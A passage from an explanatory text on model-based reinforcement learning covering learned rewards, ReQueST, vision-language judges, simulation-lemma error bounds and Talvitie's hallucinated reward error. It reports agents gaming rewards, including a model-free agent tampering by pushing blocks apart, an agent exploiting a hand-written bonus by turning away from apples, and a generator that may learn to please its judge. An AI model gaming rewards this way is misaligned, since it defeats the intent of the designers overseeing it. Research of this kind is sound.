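Planning in a learned world model also changes the dynamics, since the model never matches the house exactly. With a good model, though, the wrong reward has to be extreme to do much harm. If the model predicts a spill 12% of the time instead of 10%, the wrong reward in the table averages 1.2 instead of 1. For the average to reach 5, the reward would have to be −19 for a dry crossing and 181 for a spill. A designer can rule out such values by limiting the size of the rewards.

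Comparisons avoid the bucket problem, because a person who sees a spill next to a dry crossing will choose the dry one. But they give no information about events that never appear in the clips. If the robot learned in a bungalow, the clips contain no stairs, so nobody has compared driving past them with falling down them. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments. Their results assume that people choose as the learning algorithm expects, an assumption that also weakens inverse reward design.

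### Judging behaviour before it happens

Clips of real behaviour can show a fall only after the robot has fallen. A world model can generate a video of the fall instead, so the owner can say what she thinks of it while the robot is still on its charger. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method called ReQueST on this idea. It fits a world model to recorded behaviour and then searches for imagined trajectories τ that would be useful to ask about, by maximising

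J(τ) + λ ln p(τ)

J(τ) measures how useful the question is, and p(τ) is the probability that the world model gives the trajectory. A larger λ makes the questions more realistic but less adventurous. ReQueST uses four versions of J, which look for:

- trajectories on which several reward models disagree;
- trajectories with the highest predicted reward, because a planner would choose them and some may be overrated;
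- trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour;
- trajectories unlike those already labelled.

The user labels each imagined step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward models train on the labels. The process repeats until the user is satisfied with what the models rate highly and poorly. The robot then plans with the learned reward and the same dynamics model.

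One of the 2019 experiments used a square with a goal region near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. Agents started in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right corner during the test, where they had to get around the trap to reach the goal. Agents that could get labels only for places they had visited rarely came across the trap in training, and they entered it in 75% of the test runs. The ReQueST agent never entered it, and its reward model identified every unsafe state. Early in training, this model wrongly predicted the highest rewards for positions beyond the goal. ReQueST therefore requested labels for those positions, and the labels corrected the error before the agent acted on it.

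However, the user in these experiments was a program with access to the true reward, and the dynamics in the square were written by hand. In the square, the method had no advantage when agents started the test in the same place as in training. In a car-racing game, where the world model had to learn from images, the search initially produced incomprehensible videos, even with a high λ. Reddy and colleagues solved this by starting each video from a real image and keeping it close to what the model predicted. ReQueST then did better than learning from real driving, mainly because its videos covered more varied situations, including leaving the road.

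### A test with human raters

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. A simulated agent saw a three-dimensional arena through its own camera and had to eat three apples by moving close to them. One apple lay behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the task, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

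Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to visit every part, including the edges, without falling off. Their 15,000 recordings trained the dynamics model. Contractors then spent ten hours rating 700 imagined clips. They drew a curve under each clip to show how well the agent was doing at every moment, rather than comparing clips with each other. Values were higher closer to an apple and lowest near the edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 from searches for the highest and lowest predicted reward. To act, the agent imagined 128 random action sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one and planned again.

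The agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved randomly ate one and fell about half the time. A standard model-free agent that received the true reward learned to eat all three, but even in its best case it fell more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer safety violations, all of them slips by the contractors while recording their exploration. Removing the recordings with slips did not significantly change how safely the finished agent behaved.

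The other version of the task tested for reward tampering. The distance between two blocks in the arena set how much reward the model-free agent received, and it learned to push the blocks apart and ate hardly any apples. The contractors gave low ratings whenever the agent came close to a block. ReQueST agents got their reward from the model of those ratings, and they were the only agents that succeeded at the task.

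The learned reward still needed a hand-written addition. Since the ratings rose with closeness to an apple, the agent could have collected the most reward by standing beside one forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 100 points for a high predicted reward followed by a sudden drop, which normally meant that the agent had eaten the apple. Sometimes the agent triggered the bonus without eating, by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away to make the predicted reward drop, and then did it again.

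### People judge the model's errors too

The imagined clips were often blurred, and apples appeared and disappeared in them. The contractors had instructions to rate a clip 0 from the moment an apple vanished as the agent approached, and to treat the apple as new if it came back. They also had to give 0 if the picture became too blurred to follow. These rules teach the reward model to reward apples that the dynamics model made up, although they are sensible for judging how good the picture looks. They also rate a blur (0) above a clear view of the edge (−1).

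Asking the owner for more feedback would not fix this, because if the imagined video wrongly shows the mop leaving a greasy floor spotless, she will give it full marks every time.

Rahtz and colleagues suspected that most of the reward model's mistakes came from the poor quality of the imagined video. The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 rated clips, while the dynamics model kept improving with more data, up to about 100,000 recordings. They also found no good way to check a reward model without using the real environment. Its error on held-out test clips poorly predicted the agent's performance, so they chose its settings by trying out agents in the arena, which a designer using ReQueST to avoid real accidents can't do safely.

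Video models have improved since, though in 2025 items in Dreamer 4's imagined inventory still changed by themselves. Even a perfect video would not solve the problem of the diamond in the vault, where the plan looks good on camera because the camera shows a false picture. This matters for ReQueST, which depends on people recognising unsafe states by sight.

### Vision-language models as judges

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it can rate a video against a written instruction, and it costs much less than a human rater. For *ReWorld*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate recordings of robot arms from 1 to 6 for physical realism, plausible movement, task completion and visual quality. They turned the ratings into about 235,000 pairs of videos. A contractor in the arena experiment needed 90 seconds per clip, and at that rate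 a person would take almost 6,000 hours to rate that many clips.

Peng and colleagues chose pairs that differed clearly on one criterion and as little as possible on the others. A smaller video network then learned a separate score R_k for each criterion k, using the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −ln P(A preferred to B) = ln(1 + exp(−(R_k(A) − R_k(B))))

A second loss of the same form, applied to their weighted sum, keeps the four scores on comparable scales. The smaller network is faster than GPT-4o and always gives the same video the same score, whereas GPT-4o's ratings can change with the wording of the prompt.

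Five experts rated 300 videos to check the network against human judgement. The network agreed with the experts' preferences 85.3% of the time overall, but only 79.1% on physical realism, its weakest criterion. Physical realism may be the most important of the four criteria for a planner, because a plan that works only under impossible physics will fail in the house. A vision-language judge also shares the human rater's main limitation, since it has access only to the imagined video and cannot determine whether the real mop would leave a smear.

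### Training the world model with a learned reward

Peng and colleagues use their reward model to change the world model itself, whereas ReQueST uses its reward model to score behaviour and keeps the dynamics model fixed. They start with Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates a video from a starting image and a written instruction, and train it further on robot recordings. The reward model then scores new videos from Cosmos, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring videos more likely.

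The learning algorithm needs to know how much more probable each video has become after an update, which is impractical to calculate for this kind of generator. Peng and colleagues estimate it from how well the generator can restore the video after they add noise to it. If L_old and L_new are the restoration errors before and after the update, then

new probability / old probability ≈ exp(L_old − L_new)

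If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, the video counts as about 10.5% more probable.

The retrained generator's overall score on the ReWorld benchmark rose from 54.4 to 61.9. On a scale of 1 to 10, plausible movement improved from 4.2 to 5.6 and physical realism from 5.1 to 5.9. But GPT-4o gave both these scores and the ratings used to build the reward model, so part of the gain may come from the generator learning to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. Among the measures that did not involve GPT-4o, three improved and two got slightly worse. The main experiments do not test whether a robot acts better with the retrained model.

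Rewarding a generator for showing completed tasks is also risky if a planner will use it, because the generator may learn to show success whatever the robot does. A planner needs to know when the robot will drop a cup, whereas someone who wants example videos of the robot picking up a cup wants to see it succeed. Dreamer 4 avoided a similar bias by training video prediction only on ordinary play.

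A reward for a world model can come from real outcomes instead of a judge. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains language models to predict, in text, the result of an action. A prediction earns 1 point if a separate text-comparison model finds its meaning close enough to the real outcome, and 0 otherwise. On a text-based game about household tasks, this training raised the average score from 13.0 to 32.6 without any reward for completing the tasks. The paper reports that the method was less prone to reward hacking than using a language model as the judge. But the method needs a real outcome to compare each prediction with, so it cannot score imagined events that never happened, such as a robot falling down the stairs.

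## How reward errors and dynamics errors add up

The reward model and the dynamics model will both be slightly wrong, whether the designer fits the reward model to measured rewards or to human judgements. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, limits how far these errors can move a fixed policy's value in the learned model from its value in the real environment.

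### The simulation lemma

Suppose that all rewards, real and predicted, lie between 0 and 1. No policy can then be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Two numbers describe the errors:

- ε is the largest difference between the real and the predicted reward for any state and action.
- δ is the largest *total variation distance* between the real and the predicted next states, which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. If the robot really gets through a narrow door 90% of the time and the model predicts 91%, the distance is 0.01.

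By the Bellman equation, the real value V(s) is the reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The predicted value V̂(s) has the same form, with the model's reward and next states. The difference between them splits into three parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = (r − r̂) + γ(E[V̂(s′)] − Ê[V̂(s′)]) + γE[V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

Here E averages over the real next states and Ê over the predicted ones. The first part is at most ε. The second part compares two averages of the same values V̂. At most δ of the probability is in the wrong place, and moving it from the worst state to the best changes the average by at most δ/(1 − γ). The third part is the value error one step later, multiplied by γ. If D is the largest value error in any state, then

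D ≤ ε + γδ/(1 − γ) + γD

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the simulation lemma:

D ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

Suppose the robot's reward model is off by up to 0.05 and its dynamics model misplaces up to 1% of the probability at each step.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Reward term | 0.5 | 5 |
| Dynamics term | 0.9 | 99 |
| Bound on the value error | 1.4 | 104 |

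At γ = 0.9, the bound puts the predicted value within 1.4 points of the real one. At γ = 0.99, the bound exceeds the largest possible value, so it gives no information.

The reward term grows in proportion to the effective horizon because a reward error affects only the step on which it occurs, and about 1/(1 − γ) steps count. A dynamics error also affects every later step. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot gets through the door, it also adds all the points for cleaning the next room. One such error can change the predicted total by up to 1/(1 − γ), and it can occur at any of the 1/(1 − γ) steps that count, so the dynamics term grows with the square of the horizon. When the effective horizon rises from 10 to 100 steps, the reward term grows by a factor of 10 and the dynamics term by a factor of 110.

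*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) describes dynamics errors as growing linearly because it measures them against the largest possible value, which also grows with the horizon. By this measure, the reward term in the example stays at 5% while the dynamics term rises from 9% to 99%. Jiang considers linear growth generally the best one can hope for when learning from single steps, and notes that popular model-free methods often do worse.

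### A tighter bound

The simulation lemma overstates the damage from errors in the dynamics model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the lemma's recursion, which lets the model misplace another fraction δ of the probability at every step, regardless of how much is left. With δ = 0.01, the misplaced total reaches 100% of the probability after 100 steps and 200%, which is impossible, after 200.

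In fact, the model can only misplace probability that is still in the right place. After t steps, the real and the predicted distributions therefore still share at least (1 − δ)ᵗ of their probability, which is 37% after 100 steps and 13% after 200. On the shared part, the rewards differ by at most ε. On the rest, they can differ by at most 1. The error at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − δ)ᵗ, and the discounted sum over all steps is

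D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With a perfect reward model (ε = 0) and δ = 0.01, the bound at γ = 0.9 is 10 − 1/0.109 ≈ 0.83, only slightly below the old dynamics term of 0.9. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 − 1/0.0199 ≈ 49.7, about half the old term of 99. With the reward error of ε = 0.05, the two bounds rise to about 1.28 and 52.3.

Lobel and Parr also show that nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose the robot keeps the kitchen clean forever and earns 1 point per step, so its real value at γ = 0.99 is 100. The model predicts the same reward but adds a 1% chance at each step that the robot breaks down for good and earns nothing more, which lowers the predicted value to 50.3. The predicted breakdowns have the same effect as lowering the discount factor to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps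 to about 50. If instead the real robot had these breakdowns and the model left them out, the model would predict about twice the real value.

The old formula is a good approximation when δ is much smaller than 1 − γ, but it fails for accurate models with long horizons. At DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, with δ = 0.01 and a perfect reward model, the tight bound on the error is about 77% of the largest possible value.

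The bound doubles when a planner chooses between policies. The model may underestimate the best policy's value by up to D and overestimate another's by up to D, so the planner may choose a policy up to 2D worse than the best one. In the example with both errors, the loss is at most about 2.6 points out of 10 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the tight bound is 2 × 52.3 = 104.6 points out of 100, so even it guarantees nothing about the chosen plan.

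### Bounds for the errors that training reduces

Both bounds use the largest error in any state, although a model that is hopeless about the attic does no harm if the robot never goes there. Jiang gives a version that averages the dynamics error over the states and actions that the policy really reaches. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, also give an exact formula. For a task with H steps and no discounting, the real return minus the predicted return is

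Σ E[(r − r̂) + (average of V̂ over real next states − average of V̂ over predicted next states)]

The sum runs over the H steps, and E averages over the situations that the policy reaches in the real environment. Since this is an equation, errors in opposite directions can cancel. But the designer can measure the errors only in situations she has data for, and a new policy may take the robot into situations that the data doesn't cover.

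Training usually doesn't reduce δ directly either. Many models predict a single next state and learn by minimising its squared distance from the real one, but total variation distance doesn't depend on how close a wrong prediction is. If the predicted image differs from the real one by one shade in one pixel, the squared distance is tiny, but δ is 1 because the model has put all its probability on the wrong image.

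Jiang uses this to explain why model-based methods have a bad reputation for *compounding error*, the build-up of errors over a rollout. He thinks the errors probably accumulate no faster than the theory allows, but a small squared error at each step is not the kind of small error the lemma requires.

A small squared error is enough to keep the value error small when value changes smoothly with the state. If moving the state by a distance d never changes the predicted value by more than L × d, and every prediction is off by at most d, the value error is at most γLd/(1 − γ). Suppose the robot's position is off by up to 2 centimetres, and the predicted value changes by at most half a point per metre. At γ = 0.99, the error is then at most 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.02/0.01 = 0.99 points out of 100. Near the top of the stairs, the value might fall from 80 to 0 within those 2 centimetres. L would then have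 to be at least 4,000 points per metre, which would make the bound useless.

### A correct reward for the wrong state

The lemma has separate terms for the two models, but a planner uses them one after the other. At each step, the dynamics model produces an imagined state ŝ in place of the real state s, and the reward model R̂ scores it. If R is the true reward function, the error in the predicted reward is

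R̂(ŝ) − R(s) = [R̂(ŝ) − R(ŝ)] + [R(ŝ) − R(s)]

The first bracket is the reward model's error on the imagined state. The second can remain even with a perfect reward model. If mopping the greasy kitchen would really leave 5 tiles clean but the dynamics model predicts 8, the planner expects 3 points too many. The designer will find no errors if she tests that perfect reward model on real images, and training it on more real images won't help. In the simulation lemma, this error belongs to the dynamics term.

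The size of the second bracket depends on how far the imagined state has drifted and how sharply the reward changes with the state. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derive a bound that keeps track of the drift. Their models represent a situation as a network, such as a set of software agents and tools with connections between them, and predict how the network changes. In simplified form, planning H steps ahead loses at most

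2Cη × Φ + 2ε × (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)

where η is the error of a single prediction and C combines several constants, including one for the reward. The factor Φ adds up the drift:

Φ = Σ γᵗ(1 + ρ + … + ρᵗ⁻¹), for t = 1 to H − 1

Each prediction adds a new error and multiplies existing errors by ρ. If ρ is 1.1 and γ is 0.99, planning 50 steps ahead instead of 10 raises Φ, the factor for dynamics errors, from about 56 to about 7,500. The factor for reward errors rises only from 9.6 to 39.5. If ρ is 0.9, existing errors shrink with each prediction, and Φ rises only from about 33 to about 300.

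Such worst-case growth rates can be far too pessimistic. Song and Cai tested models on seven kinds of network with 50 nodes each. They estimated a growth factor of about 9 for a simple chain and 225 for a network in which every node connects to every other. After 32 steps, the median error was tiny on both, and the fully connected network's error was about a third of the chain's. Errors that grew 225-fold at each step would have ruined the rollout almost immediately. But rollouts diverged in all three runs on networks with a few highly connected hubs, where the estimated factor was only 24. Larger estimates tended to go with faster error growth, but they predicted the final error poorly. On every kind of network, plans lost much more at 32 steps than at one.

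### Small errors that change a choice and large ones that don't

A bound gives the most damage an error can do, but it doesn't predict the actual damage. Min and colleagues, whose experiments appear below, cite an earlier paper on this problem, *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020). *Objective mismatch* means that engineers train a model to predict accurately but then use it to choose actions, and a model that predicts more accurately may be worse for choosing actions.

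Zhu and colleagues construct two extreme cases. In the first, a robot has one attempt at cleaning a floor and earns 1 point if it succeeds. Sweeping actually works 50% of the time and mopping 49%. The model is right about sweeping but predicts 51% for mopping, so δ is 0.02 and the robot wrongly chooses to mop. Any smaller error can also lead to the wrong choice if the two options are close enough. But the robot loses only 0.01 points on average, because the options are almost equally good.

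In the second case, sweeping works 25% of the time and mopping 75%, and the model predicts both correctly. But it also predicts that the hall light will be on afterwards. The light is always off, so the real and predicted next states never match, and δ has its maximum value of 1. The light doesn't affect the reward, so the model still gives every policy exactly the right value.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a designer should compare the model's error with the advantage one option has over another. If the model's estimates may be off by two percentage points, a designer can use them to choose between options estimated at 25% and 75%, but not between options estimated at 49% and 50%.

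Jiang describes a case in which the true model has a higher training loss than a false one. In a version with the cleaning robot, the spill behind a door is equally likely to be greasy or sugary. The mop works only on grease and the brush only on sugar. The right tool earns 1 point and the wrong one earns nothing, and in the training data the robot picked its tool at random. Suppose the designer uses a loss like MuZero's but includes only the reward errors.

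- The true model imagines one of the two spills at random. Half the time it imagines the wrong one, and its predicted reward is then off by 1. The average squared error is 0.5.
- A false model always imagines a blend of the two spills, on which either tool earns half a point. It is off by 0.5 every time, for an average squared error of 0.25.

Training would therefore select the false model. A robot that looks at the spill before choosing a tool always earns 1 point, but the false model predicts only 0.5 for this policy. The example requires the spill to be random, because a true model that could predict the spill with certainty would have no error.

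Zhu and colleagues also prove that watching a robot can't always show whether its planner or its world model is at fault. They split a planning agent's loss into the part that would remain with a perfect world model and the part caused by errors in its actual model. They then construct environments in which the robot behaves identically and gets the same results, even though its loss divides differently between the two parts. The environments differ only in the results of actions the robot never tries. In a simulation with 400 pairs of such environments, guesses based on past behaviour were right 50.25% of the time. Testing the untried actions raised this to 100%.

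### Errors that the planner uses

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much the location of an error matters. Their agent moves on an 8 × 8 grid and has 60 steps to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter for the task, such as the position of the key and whether the agent is carrying it. The other six describe a colour, a blinking light and two moving objects, none of which affects the task.

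To control the errors, Wang and colleagues added random noise to predictions made with the grid's true rules. They created 48 models by varying the noise in the relevant and irrelevant numbers separately, and also trained seven neural networks. The same kind of planner searched every action sequence in each model, up to four steps ahead for the noisy models and two for the networks. It scored the predicted states with the true reward and exact values, so any failures came from errors in the predicted states.

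Two of the noisy models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had noise only in the irrelevant numbers, and the agent using it reached the goal in 97% of runs, as often as with a perfect model. The second had most of its noise in the relevant numbers, and the agent using it succeeded in 37% of runs. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with more success. The correlation was −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers alone.

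The experiment partly guaranteed this result because the planner used only the six relevant numbers, so noise in the others could not affect its choices. Wang and colleagues point out that a learned reward model may also use irrelevant features that happen to correlate with relevant ones. If a cleaning robot's reward model has learned to associate bright images with clean floors, an error in the predicted lighting can change the plan.

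The results for relevant errors were less predictable. Small amounts of noise did no harm, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square, but success collapsed once the noise exceeded that level. The same noise did more harm when the planner looked further ahead, as expected if errors compound.

Which errors matter also depends on the reward. One model had noise in the colour and another had noise in the blinking light, and the first had a slightly lower total error. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In a second task, the colour showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a trap. The model with noise in the colour then succeeded 82% of the time, while the other stayed at 97%.

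For the seven neural networks, neither total error nor relevant error reliably predicted success. The network with the lowest relevant error, 0.011, succeeded in only 4% of runs. It had learned to predict only the relevant numbers, and the others drifted during rollouts to values absent from its training data. In a separate test, a network was trained on random behaviour, which rarely included the agent picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned that the agent carries the key after touching it. In its rollouts the door stayed shut, and the agent never reached the goal. Giving more weight to picking up the key and opening the door produced the best of the seven networks, with a success rate of 79%, compared with 75% for ordinary training on the same amount of data.

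Wang and colleagues knew which numbers were relevant because they had designed the grid. When they tried to estimate relevance from data, the method failed. Relevance would probably be even harder to estimate in a latent state, whose features are unnamed.

### Errors that all plans share

A planner compares plans, so it can tolerate an error that affects all of them equally. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separate such shared errors from errors in the differences between plans. They start a simulator from the same state many times, run a different sequence of actions each time, and compare the real final latent states z with the predictions p. If z̄ and p̄ are the averages over all the sequences, then

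average of ‖p − z‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(p − p̄) − (z − z̄)‖²

The first term on the right is the shared error. The second is the error in the differences between the plans' outcomes.

Suppose one plan would really leave the robot 1 metre short of its charger and another 3 metres short. Three models predict the outcomes as follows:

| Model | First plan | Second plan | Average squared error | Choice |
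|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts both plans 5 metres too far back | 6 metres short | 8 metres short | 25 | Right |
| Puts both plans 5 metres too far forward | 4 metres past | 2 metres past | 25 | Wrong |
| Swaps the two plans | 3 metres short | 1 metre short | 4 | Wrong |

The model with the lowest error makes the wrong choice. A shared error can also cause harm by moving the better plan's predicted outcome past the goal.

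Min and colleagues tested four kinds of latent world model, including DreamerV3, on four simulated tasks, such as moving a robot arm and pushing a block. For each task they used 256 starting states, with 300 action sequences from each. They used the real outcomes to correct either the shared error or the differences, and checked how well the planner's scores matched the physical results. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better rankings of plans and better top choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. The results for the other combinations did not clearly show this reversal.

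In an experiment with another model, LeWorldModel, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks, so there is no general rule about which error to fix first. Both corrections also require knowing the real outcome in advance, so a planner can't use them, though they can help to diagnose one.

The same method can show whether errors come from the dynamics or the reward. These planners use the distance to a goal image as their score, in place of a reward. Min and colleagues replaced LeWorldModel's predictions with latent states computed from what really happened, and left the score unchanged. On the robot-arm task, the correlation between the planner's ranking and the physical results rose from 0.46 to 0.98, so most of the error came from the predictions. On a task with a cube, the correlation stayed near zero, so the score was useless even with the real outcomes and a better dynamics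 model would not have helped.

Training to reduce squared error can also make a model understate the effects of actions. Let g be the size of the predicted differences between plans relative to the real ones, and let c measure how well their directions agree, from −1 to 1. The squared error in the differences, relative to their real size, is

(1 − c²) + (g − c)²

If the directions agree only weakly, with c = 0.3, a model that predicts differences of the right size (g = 1) has an error of 0.91 + 0.49 = 1.40, while one that predicts no differences (g = 0) has an error of 1. The error is lowest, at 0.91, when the model shrinks the differences to 30% of their real size. On the block-pushing task, further training reduced the predicted differences over 20 steps from 71% to 25% of their real size, without clearly improving their direction.

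Min and colleagues then tried to correct these errors by training with six losses over 72 runs. Some losses improved the predicted differences, but none of the new ones clearly improved planning compared with ordinary training of the same length. On the robot-arm task, one new loss reduced the error in the differences by 8.4%, while the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points (margin of error −8.1 to 3.5). In an earlier test, they removed the part of LeWorldModel's training that keeps it from giving every image nearly the same latent state. The prediction error fell about ten-thousandfold, but the planner did worse on every task.

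## Rewarding states that exist only in the model

A mistaken dynamics model often predicts a situation that could occur, such as eight clean tiles instead of five, and a good reward function can score it. But the model can also predict an image that no camera will record, such as a tile that is half floor and half cat. The robot can't visit such a state, so nobody can collect a real reward for it, yet the planner needs a reward for every step of a rollout.

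*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies what reward to assign to states that exist only in the model. Engineers often learn the dynamics and the reward separately, and Talvitie agrees that this works if the dynamics model can become accurate. If it can't, the best reward model depends on the particular mistakes the dynamics model makes.

### The malformed explosion

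Talvitie's example is a simple video game called Shooter. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires bullets up at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point. A hit adds 10 points, or 20 if the bullet strikes the bullseye in the middle of the target. The target then explodes, and the explosion shows how many points the hit was worth.

The agent's dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next screen using only a window of the current screen, 7 pixels wide and 5 high, centred on that pixel. This window is slightly too small. When a bullet is about to strike a target, it lies just outside the window for some of the target's pixels, so the model predicts those pixels as if there were no bullet. It predicts the other pixels correctly, and the result is a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

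Someone who knows the rules might write a reward function that checks each target for a real explosion and gives 10 or 20 points if there is one. This function is correct on every screen the game can produce, but on the malformed screen it detects no explosion and gives 0. In the agent's rollouts, firing therefore loses a point even when the shot hits the bullseye, so a planner has no reason to fire.

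Talvitie suggests that the best reward for the malformed screen is 20, because in the real game the agent would have hit a bullseye. No amount of data from that game can show this, since a reward function could give the malformed screen any value and still be right about every real screen.

### Comparing rewards step by step

To measure how well a reward model handles such screens, Talvitie runs the dynamics model and the real game side by side, from the same starting state and with the same actions. After t steps, the game is in state s_t and the model is in state z_t. The *hallucinated reward error* is the average difference between the real reward and the predicted one, discounted and added up over the rollout:

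Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E|R(s_t, a_t) − R̂(z_t, a_t)|, for t = 1 to T

The reward model R̂ scores the imagined state, but the formula compares that score with the reward the agent actually receives at that step. An error in the reward model can therefore cancel an error in the dynamics.

Talvitie proves that the average error in the predicted values never exceeds this sum. Suppose the agent fires at step 1 and hits a bullseye at step 3, and the model predicts everything correctly except the explosion. The real rewards are −1, 0 and 20. The hand-written function predicts −1, 0 and 0, which at γ = 0.9 gives a hallucinated reward error of 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. A reward model that gives the malformed screen 20 points has zero error.

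The usual kind of bound, like the simulation lemma, adds the reward error on real states to a separate term for dynamics errors. In Talvitie's version, the dynamics term is

2M × Σ γᵗ × (probability that the model predicts the wrong next state), for t = 1 to T − 1

where M is the range of possible rewards, here 21 points. For the same three steps, this comes to 2 × 21 × 0.81 ≈ 34, whichever reward the malformed screen gets. The usual bound can't distinguish the useless reward model from the ideal one, because it treats every wrong state as if its reward were as wrong as possible. Hallucinated reward error counts only the actual difference in reward. Where the imagined state is correct, it equals the ordinary reward error, and elsewhere it can be at most M per step, so Talvitie can show that it never exceeds the usual bound.

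A small value error still doesn't guarantee a good plan. Talvitie's planner tries each action in the model, follows it with random actions, and picks the action with the highest average return. Its loss can be up to 4/(1 − γ) times the average value error (40 times at γ = 0.9), plus a term for the limits of the planner.

### What the bound assumes

The proof requires an environment without randomness. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Talvitie (2016), uses a coin toss to show why. Heads earns 1 point and tails earns nothing. Even with a perfect model, the imagined toss differs from the real one half the time, so a perfect reward model has a hallucinated reward error of 0.5. Training the reward model on imagined tosses paired with real rewards would do harm, because the real toss is independent of the imagined one. With a squared loss, the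 reward model would learn to give half a point to both heads and tails.

The same problem arises in a deterministic environment if the agent chooses its actions separately in the model and in reality. An agent that sets the coin at random might choose heads in one and tails in the other. The bound therefore covers only *blind* policies, which choose actions without using the current state. These include random actions and the fixed sequences that the cross-entropy method tries, but not a Dreamer policy, which chooses each action from the latent state.

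Talvitie considers these assumptions less restrictive than they look. Random actions are a common choice for rollouts, and many environments that seem random are merely complicated. Atari games, for example, are fully deterministic, although players often experience them as random. It is harder to tell whether a house with a cat in it is deterministic, because the robot can't restart it from exactly the same state.

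### Training on imagined states and real rewards

Talvitie turns the bound into a training procedure by adding reward learning to an existing algorithm, Hallucinated DAgger-MC. Each round works as follows:

1. The software picks starting points, half of them from situations that the current plan leads to and most of the rest from or just after situations that a good plan would probably visit.
2. From each starting point, it runs the real game and the dynamics model with the same random actions.
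3. At each step, it stores the imagined state and the action together with the real next state, to train the dynamics model.
4. It also stores the imagined state and the action together with the real reward, to train the reward model. Later steps count for less, as in the bound.
5. It retrains both models, and the planner uses them in the next round.

Standard training would store the real state in steps 3 and 4. Storing the imagined state instead trains the dynamics model to return to a sensible prediction after a mistake and the reward model to predict rewards for mistaken states.

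The procedure eventually produces good plans if the starting points cover what a good policy would visit, the planner's own error is small, and the learning algorithms work well enough. This holds even if no accurate dynamics model exists, as long as some reward model has a low hallucinated reward error. But the procedure may miss the best pair of dynamics and reward models, because it trains the dynamics model without regard to the reward, and a less accurate dynamics model might make the rewards easier to predict.

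### Three versions of Shooter

Talvitie tested three reward models: the hand-written function, a model trained on real screens, and a model trained on imagined screens. The learned models added up points for patterns of 3 × 3 pixels, which is enough to predict every real reward exactly. Talvitie combined each reward model with both standard and self-correcting training of the dynamics. For each action, the planner ran 50 random rollouts of 20 steps. The results are averages over 50 trials.

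In the first version of the game, the dynamics model had a window of 7 × 7 pixels, which was enough to predict every pixel. In the second, the bullseyes moved from side to side. The model used only the current screen, so it couldn't predict which way a bullseye in the centre would move. In the third, the bullseyes stayed still but the window shrank to 7 × 5 pixels, which produced the malformed explosions. The table gives the results with self-correcting dynamics.

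| | Hand-written reward | Trained on real screens | Trained on imagined screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate window | Slightly worse than with standard dynamics | Better than hand-written | About as good as with a perfect model |
| Moving bullseyes | Much better than with standard dynamics | Better than hand-written | Best |
| Window too small | Fails | Poor | About as good as with a perfect model |

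With standard dynamics training, the planner did well in the first version and failed in the other two. The agent can score without hitting the moving bullseyes, but a single misplaced pixel makes the imagined screen unlike anything in the training data, which causes more errors on the next screen. Talvitie had found earlier that such a model predicts that targets will vanish within a few steps. Self-correcting training prevents this. Training the reward on imagined screens improved the results further, and even raised the planner with standard dynamics above random play.

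When the window was too small, the model with self-correcting dynamics produced stable rollouts but still couldn't generate the explosion. As a result, only a reward model trained on imagined screens could reliably detect a hit.

The hand-written function did worse than the learned ones even in the first version, where an accurate dynamics model was possible. It requires a specific arrangement of pixels, so one wrong pixel can remove the whole reward. The learned models generalised to screens they had not seen, though Talvitie calls it a coincidence that this generalisation helped when training used only real screens. All the experiments use one small deterministic game, so they show that a correct reward function can ruin a plan, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

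### A reward tied to one model's mistakes

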